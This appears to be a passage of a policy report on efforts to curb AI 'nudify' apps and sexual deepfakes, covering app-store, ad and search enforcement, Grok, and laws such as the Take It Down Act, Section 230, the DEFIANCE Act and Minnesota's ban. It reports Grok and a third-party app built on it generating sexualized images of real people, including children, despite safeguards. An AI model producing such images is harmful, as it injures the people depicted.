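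Apple also tightened its rules in October, three days after the researchers contacted it about their findings. Developers must now actively prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Developers who hide a nudify feature from Apple's reviewers can lose their accounts as well as the app, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. Sherman notes that Apple's rules already prohibited these apps. The threat of losing their accounts may deter some developers, but Apple's problem had been enforcement, which a clearer rule alone doesn't fix.

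### Pressure from city and state officials

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. He gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). TechSpot reported that Chiu accused the companies in the letters of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography because they host the apps, process the payments and keep a share.

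Apple replied the day the news broke. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, it had removed three of the eight apps, was closing their developers' accounts, and had warned the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal, which leaves one app unaccounted for. Google said only that it acts on apps people report. The letters got a quick response on the apps they named, but the October test found 135 nudify apps two months after the deadline.

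State officials had acted earlier, in August 2025, when the attorneys general of 47 states and territories asked leading technology and financial companies to act against nonconsensual sexual images. The companies largely ignored these requests, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group in a coalition pressing for legal action. UltraViolet's sister organization leads the coalition, which in May asked state attorneys general to act against Apple and Google. Sherman's group followed with a letter from more than 12,000 people. NCOSE is therefore one of many groups making similar demands of Apple and Google, and its influence would be hard to separate from theirs even if either company wanted to explain its decisions.

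EPIC cites an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days. X first limited image generation to paying customers, then promised to stop people from using Grok to put others in bikinis or other revealing clothes. NCOSE had condemned the feature, but regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had also opened investigations, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Legal action was a much more serious threat to X than a place on NCOSE's list.

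The fix was partial. In the April tests, the Grok app refused to undress women in photos, but a Tokyo developer's app that ran on Grok undressed them immediately. The developer said he hadn't known it could produce "such extreme content." Virginia and Oregon have since sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualized images made with Grok.

### Ads and search results

NCOSE asked Meta in 2024 to ban and remove all ads for nudify apps. Meta's rules already banned them, but in 2025 CBS News found hundreds on its platforms. Shortly afterward, Meta announced new technology to detect the ads even when they contained no nudity. It also said it had given other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify services since March. Meta said it was suing Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, for repeatedly evading its ad reviews.

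NCOSE's *Meta Pledges Action After Hundreds of Nudifying App Ads Exposed* thanks supporters for pressing Meta to change, but also reports that the announcement came shortly after the CBS investigation. The investigation is the better explanation, because a year had passed since NCOSE listed Meta, and its 2025 list didn't name any companies. NCOSE was more careful about the result than about the cause, and said it would watch whether the ads declined.

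Ads for nudify apps on Meta's platforms don't seem to have declined enough. In September 2026, Chiu wrote to Meta about 332 Facebook and Instagram ads that the Tech Transparency Project had found, all containing apparent AI-generated CSAM (*Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). Of these, 298 led to AI image or video apps, and the researchers confirmed that 182 led to apps that could digitally undress people or put them in sex videos.

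When the researchers reported 129 ads still running, Meta took at least a week to review them and replied that 73 did not break its rules. In some cases it removed one ad and approved an identical one, which its matching technology was supposed to prevent. After a first batch of 53 such ads came to light in August, Meta had said that many of them predated its newest detection tools. Chiu answered that hundreds more had run since then. The lawsuit against one developer may have been worthwhile, but Meta's own review system remained the weak point.

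Google's record on advertising is similar. NCOSE's 2024 list of victories includes Google banning ads for deepfake pornography services and removing 27 nudify ads, and YouTube removing 11 channels and over 120 videos. Yet in 2026 Google advertised the "forced sex" app in its own store, which such a ban should have stopped.

Google also changed its search engine in 2024, mainly so that fewer fake explicit images would appear when someone searched for a person by name. The change helps people whose images are already online, but it mostly didn't affect the sites that generate them. That year 404 Media reported that searches for "undress apps" and "best deepfake nudes" brought up promoted results for such services, despite Google's ad rules. Patane later found promotional documents on university and government websites, which suggests that the services' sellers still thought search traffic was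 worth pursuing.

### Payment and hosting

NCOSE appears to have made few demands of payment firms over nudify apps, which is surprising since it was part of the campaign that led Visa and Mastercard to drop Pornhub. State and city officials have done more on payments, through the attorneys general's letters to financial companies and Chiu's argument about app store payments.

Losing a supplier can close a site, as apparently happened to Mr. Deepfakes. NCOSE had drawn attention to the site before it closed, telling GitHub in a 2024 letter that GitHub was among the ten websites that sent Mr. Deepfakes the most visitors. But NCOSE's own lawyer linked the closure to the Take It Down Act, not to an NCOSE campaign.

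In 2024 San Francisco also sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited websites selling sexual deepfakes. Ten of the sites were offline by June 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. A court can enforce that ban, whereas Apple, Google and Meta can relax or fail to apply their own rules.

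## The objections: pornography, open code, free speech and who should be liable

Almost nobody defends nudify apps in public. Even Masnick (2026), whose Techdirt article *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* attacks Minnesota's ban on the apps, writes that society should shun people who use them. NCOSE's critics mostly object that its remedies would also restrict much else, from consensual pornography to general-purpose software.

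### Deepfakes or pornography

Price told the Senate that ordinary pornography is the context for sexual deepfakes. Her best evidence is that a search for "deep fake" in February 2025 returned more than 170,000 results on XVideos and XNXX, which share an owner, and that Pornhub had carried ads for deepfake sites. If the same companies profit from both kinds of material, NCOSE has a reason to pursue both.

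Her argument that pornography teaches men to abuse women is weaker. She cites studies in which 84% to 94% of men were regular consumers of pornography. If that many men watch it, watching it can't by itself explain why a small minority of them make deepfakes of women they know.

Critics suspect that NCOSE is using a concern nearly everyone shares to restrict what adults make and watch by choice. Elizabeth Nolan Brown of the libertarian magazine Reason argues that groups like it have repackaged purity culture as the protection of women and children. An article in the Anti-Trafficking Review accused NCOSE of using misleading research reports to invent a medical consensus against pornography. Sex workers' groups point out that when Visa and Mastercard dropped Pornhub, performers who sold their own videos there lost income too.

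NCOSE has used the word "exploitation" loosely, which gives critics some reason to distrust its definition of an abusive image. In 2017 it put EBSCO on its Dirty Dozen List because students could look up sexual terms in the company's research databases, which many American schools use. Some of the articles it objected to came from magazines such as Men's Health and weren't pornographic. James LaRue of the American Library Association, which NCOSE also listed, said the group often works by "suppressing content."

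NCOSE replies that apparent consent in pornography is often false. Price describes Czech Casting, a producer that allegedly lured women with offers of modeling work. Czech police charged nine people in 2020, yet XVideos still had a channel for the company in May 2025. This supports making sites verify consent, but it doesn't justify treating all pornography as abuse.

Other opponents of nudify apps ask for less. UltraViolet Action's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 54 Organizations* (2026), sent to state attorneys general in May, treats the apps as a consumer protection issue. The signers, who included EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and a coalition for missing and murdered Indigenous women, objected to the lack of consent, not to nudity.

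The child protection groups behind the "No to Nudify" call are in some ways stricter than NCOSE. Their demands appear in *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026), on the website of INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images. They want every country to pass laws within two years against developing, distributing or possessing nudify tools, and to make internet providers block them. They also want lessons about the tools in schools, and safeguards so that a ban doesn't turn children into criminals. They complain about the "normalisation of explicit imagery," in language similar to NCOSE's, but ask for no restrictions on adult pornography.

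NCOSE goes further in asking GitHub to ban tools for AI-generated pornography of any kind. Someone who doesn't share its view of pornography has little reason to support that request.

### Code with more than one use

NCOSE's case for banning whole classes of code is strongest for projects designed to undress people in photos. Anyone can copy such a project and turn it into an app, so removing it could prevent many apps. The case is weaker for most software that can make sexual deepfakes, because it also has other uses.

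Developers raised this problem in the public comments on GitHub's 2024 rule, collected under *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. One asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion and the programs built around it. People often train small add-ons that let Stable Diffusion generate any picture of a particular person, including a nude. GitHub answered that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. The developer had anticipated this answer and thought that exempting those tools would make the rule "largely ineffective," since people commonly use them for deepfakes.

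Another commenter predicted that developers would describe their tools as something else, as sellers market sex toys as massagers, and suggested that rules should target the images instead. There has since been good evidence for this prediction in the app stores, where many apps left their nudify features out of their descriptions. A third commenter compared the rule to banning kitchen knives. That comparison works for Stable Diffusion but not for a program whose only function is to undress people.

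GitHub said it would consider a project's context and how its developers described its purpose, and that developers could appeal. It wanted to limit tools "configured for harm to a mass audience." This is a reasonable defense of an imperfect rule. A skilled programmer can still adapt a general model, but the rule can be useful without preventing that, because a 14-year-old with a classmate's photo probably won't adapt one.

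GitHub's removal of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab shows how narrow the rule is in practice. According to the program's developer, GitHub's support staff told him to remove links to the site Mr. Deepfakes. GitHub said it hoped he would keep the project public with a few changes. He replied that the links led only to the site's forum, and that a policy worded this way could also cover Photoshop. He also warned that researchers would go underground, leaving nobody with material to train deepfake detectors. He said he would offer his newest work only to paying customers.

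GitHub was therefore willing to host the same code without the links. Removing them would have left the program just as capable, but it would have stopped GitHub from sending visitors to Mr. Deepfakes, which was one of NCOSE's better-documented complaints. A ban based on what code can do would go much further and would be hard to write without also covering ordinary image software. Even the "No to Nudify" signers ask for "clear exemptions for legitimate use."

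### The 48-hour rule

Price says NCOSE "helped lead" the effort to pass the Take It Down Act, and the group attended the White House signing. The bill's other powerful supporters included Melania Trump and Meta.

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Price told senators that the act targets people who create the images as well as those who upload them, but it doesn't punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private.

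The act also imposes duties on platforms, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces them. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to give people a way to request an image's removal (FTC, 2026). They must remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

Price likens this to the removal system in US copyright law, but the comparison supports the act's critics. Copyright law lets people contest the removal of what they posted and penalizes knowingly false claims, while the Take It Down Act does neither. The act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a platform with doubts about a request has an incentive to delete the image. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the deadline would push platforms toward automated filters that remove lawful posts. The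 Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supported the criminal penalties, also objected that the removal system had no safeguards against false reports. President Trump told Congress he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online."

NCOSE answers that platforms, including Twitter, ignored victims when removal was voluntary. A delay of a few days also harms someone in a deepfake more than a mistaken removal usually harms the person who posted a lawful picture. That justifies a short deadline but not the lack of an appeal, which platforms could hear after removing the image.

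Enforcement so far provides little evidence for either side. On May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reported that the agency didn't name the sites, and that violators faced penalties of up to $53,088 per offense. It also said the letters told the sites to stop offering the tools. But in its template, the FTC complains that a site has failed to meet its removal duties. On that reading, a nudify site could add a working removal form and keep generating fake nude images of people.

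In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The agency does not appear to have sued any platform under the act. Nobody has published a good count of wrongful removals, so the critics' warning remains plausible but untested.

### Grok and Section 230

Around the end of 2025, users found that Grok would publicly edit pictures of almost anyone, including children, to show them in a bikini. Musk at first encouraged this. Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, recounts that Musk had Grok put his own head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect." As criticism grew, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences." UltraViolet Action cites an estimate that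 23,000 of the roughly 3 million sexual deepfakes made in January 2026 showed children.

Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them, and xAI has begun suing users it accuses of evading its safeguards. Users deserve blame, but xAI built the feature and its owner promoted it. NCOSE's argument about enablers is more convincing here than against a company that only hosts someone else's code.

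NCOSE responded on January 16 with *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026). It urged Congress to pass eight bills, including the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the liability shield. Dani Pinter, NCOSE's chief legal officer, said federal law had let technology companies "profit off the harm they facilitate," and that repeal would let victims hold the companies accountable.

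Grok is an odd example to use against Section 230, though. The law protects a service from liability for content that someone else provides, and Grok generated these images itself. Ron Wyden, the senator who co-wrote Section 230, says it doesn't cover what an AI system produces. The lawsuits against xAI may test whether he is right. Section 230 has also never prevented federal criminal prosecution. Repeal would matter more when X hosts a deepfake someone made with another tool, or perhaps when Apple lists a nudify app.

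Defenders of Section 230 argue that a website without it would risk a lawsuit over every post and would delete anything controversial. They can point to a 2018 law, which NCOSE supported, that removed some of the protection for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days of Congress passing it, Craigslist closed its personal ads, including those from people who only wanted a date. Large platforms could probably afford the lawyers that repeal would require, but small ones might not survive.

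NCOSE is right that companies respond to legal threats, as Apple did in July to one from San Francisco. But Congress could let companies be sued for ignoring deepfakes they know about without letting every website be sued over everything its users post. Full repeal of Section 230, which Congress has not passed, goes much further than the nudify problem requires.

### The DEFIANCE Act

NCOSE has more allies on the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed an earlier version in its *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Letter* (2024). Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, says in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill is specific enough to protect online speech from censorship. Their support is good evidence that civil liberties groups don't object to legal action against deepfakes as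 such.

According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labeling the image as fake would not be a defense. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, though a victim could seek actual losses and the defendant's profits instead. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym.

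The bill fills a gap because it covers making a deepfake as well as publishing one. But it mainly targets individuals, whom Pinter calls the perpetrators, while NCOSE argues that the enablers have to pay. Few teenagers have $150,000, and many people who make deepfakes are anonymous. The bill would do little for a girl whose classmate used an app from a company she can't reach.

The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted by early December. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again.

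### Banning the tool

Minnesota has tried to prevent people from making the images at all. Its law took effect on August 1, 2026, and bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo doesn't show. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. Only one legislator opposed the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). This fits Price's argument for prevention, and NCOSE has opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

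xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts free speech. Masnick thinks it has a good case, and compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law had to pass strict scrutiny, meaning that it had to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. It passed because it covered only people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and because it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, medical treatment and education. The new law applies when the tool makes the image, whether or not the user ever shares it.

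Minnesota says it acted because of the "staggering" amount of CSAM that products like Grok generate. Masnick answers that CSAM was already illegal and that the law isn't limited to images of children. He thinks a law confined to AI-made CSAM might have survived. But that law would not have covered adults such as Molly Kelley, the Minnesotan in Price's testimony. It would be better to keep adults in the law and add clear terms on consent, along with exemptions like those in the earlier law.

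The courts have not settled the question. On September 4, federal district judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how the case will end. xAI says its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. If so, obeying the law should be fairly easy, although a large penalty for an occasional failure could lead a cautious company to block lawful images.

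Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so a ban there faces a lower legal barrier. The government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudify apps, after a campaign by the IWF and its partners. In February the IWF was still urging ministers to introduce the ban, and it also wanted the European Commission to prohibit the apps under the EU's AI Act. It argues that people will use the tools to harm children everywhere as long as they remain legal somewhere.
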